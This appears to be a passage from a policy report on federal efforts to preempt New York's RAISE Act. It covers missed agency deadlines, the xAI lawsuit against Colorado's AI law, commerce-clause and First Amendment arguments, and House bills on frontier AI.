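| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by June |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | No notice by June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that alter a model's truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 | Draft open for comment until 31 July |
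| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list as of June |

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, noted that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the delays raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through.

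Being on the Commerce Department's list would not by itself affect the RAISE Act's validity. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that state laws remain enforceable unless the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction, which could take months or years. The firm advised readers to keep complying in the meantime.

A listing could still cost New York federal grants. The order tells agencies to consider withholding some grants unless a state makes a binding agreement not to enforce a targeted AI law while it receives the money. Hochul would have trouble making that promise alone, because the separately elected Attorney General decides whether to sue under the RAISE Act.

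The FCC proceeding is the part of the order closest to the RAISE Act's subject, because it concerns reporting and disclosure. The agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, promised to open the proceeding and said, "We're open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop. But it isn't clear that Congress gave the FCC, which regulates communications, power over how companies report on AI models. Robinson+Cole's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* describes a letter in which 23 attorneys general from both parties, not including New York's, argued that the agency has no such authority.

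The FTC's draft is a smaller threat to the RAISE Act because the act doesn't regulate the content of models' output. The FTC singled out Colorado's AI law, which it said appears to make companies alter their models' output to serve the state's ideological goals.

### Lawsuits and threats

Neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have challenged the RAISE Act or SB 53 in court as of early December 2026. The closest thing to a formal threat against New York was a 19 February letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York. They urged him to include the RAISE Act and Colorado's law in the evaluation, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported. When they wrote, the enacted text was still that of the June 2025 bill, which banned unsafe releases.

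The only serious fight has been over Colorado's law, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It is the only law Trump's order mentions by name. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law before it took effect on 30 June, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department moved to join the case, alleging that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

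That argument has no obvious use against the RAISE Act, which does not regulate discrimination. But the Colorado case shows that a lawsuit can delay enforcement of a state law, and add to the pressure to rewrite it, before any judge decides whether it is valid. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By July, the legislature had repealed the disputed provision, Stateline reported.

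#### The arguments available against New York

A challenger could argue that New York is regulating interstate commerce. The Constitution limits states' power to burden trade with one another, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California law that set conditions for raising pigs whose meat was sold there, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that AI is different because a farmer can build separate pens for the California market, but a laboratory can't afford a separate training run for each state, so one state's rules change the model that everyone gets.

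This was a good argument against the June 2025 bill, since a company that changed a model to satisfy New York's release ban would probably have changed it nationwide. It is much weaker against the amended Act, which mainly requires companies to publish documents and file reports, because a developer can submit different paperwork to New York and California for the same model.

A First Amendment challenge is probably the greater danger to the RAISE Act. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers to "disclose or report information". Courts usually allow the government to require plain factual disclosures from businesses, but they are more suspicious of requirements that companies give opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies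 report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

A developer could compare that law with the duty to publish a detailed account of which capabilities it considers catastrophic and why. New York would answer that a framework describes the company's own safety procedures, not its views on public controversies, and that mass-casualty risks justify the requirement. New York has the stronger argument, but the ruling gives a challenger some support, although it doesn't bind federal courts in New York. Confidential incident reports should be easier to defend because regulators have long required companies to report accidents.

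If a court struck down the framework requirement, the rest of the Act could survive. Section 4 of S8828 limits a ruling to the provision at issue, so developers would probably still have to report incidents.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could override the RAISE Act far more reliably than an agency or a task force could. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment before formally introducing it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the text as a 269-page discussion draft.

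The draft House bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most of the RAISE Act would probably fit that description, including the frameworks and the ban on developing a frontier model without registering. New York might argue that transparency reports concern a model's release rather than its development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

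Seven weeks later, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the earlier draft. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). In their summary, the sponsors still said that one purpose was to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

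If Congress set a national standard but left stricter state laws in place, New York could keep its own reporting rule. Developers would then have to report to both governments, and the designation procedure might become useful because the DFS office could accept the federal report if it met New York's standard. Under the June draft, by contrast, New York could have lost the power to enforce its own rule even if the federal one were weaker.

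### The patchwork argument and New York's reply

The White House mainly objects that state laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Trump also says in the order that some states regulate beyond their borders. Rep. Gabe Evans and Langworthy similarly argued in their February letter, published by Evans's office, that conflicting state rules threaten American leadership in AI.

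Hochul gave New York's reply when she signed the June 2025 bill, saying that the federal government was lagging behind and that New York and California were setting a common benchmark in the meantime. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that, six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI immediately and to preserve states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

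The point about start-ups is weak when applied to the RAISE Act because the Act's expensive duties fall only on large frontier developers, the companies best able to pay lawyers in several states.

Because New York copied California's law, a large developer can reuse most of its documents, which addresses much of the complaint about cost. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core priorities, and that members of Congress are drawing on these state laws for a possible federal bill. Nearly identical laws in all fifty states would be a nuisance for developers, but would not create the chaos that the White House describes.

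However, laws with matching texts can still produce different results. New York still has its own deadline, registration and fees, and each state's officials interpret the shared definitions themselves. For example, the DFS office could require a report on an incident like the Hugging Face hack, even though California's officials did not require one for that hack. A developer that broke a promise in its framework could also face penalties in both states.

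The similarity also exposes both laws to the same legal risk. If a court ruled that SB 53's framework requirement violates the First Amendment, a developer could make the same argument in New York against the RAISE Act's nearly identical wording, although the ruling would not bind courts there.
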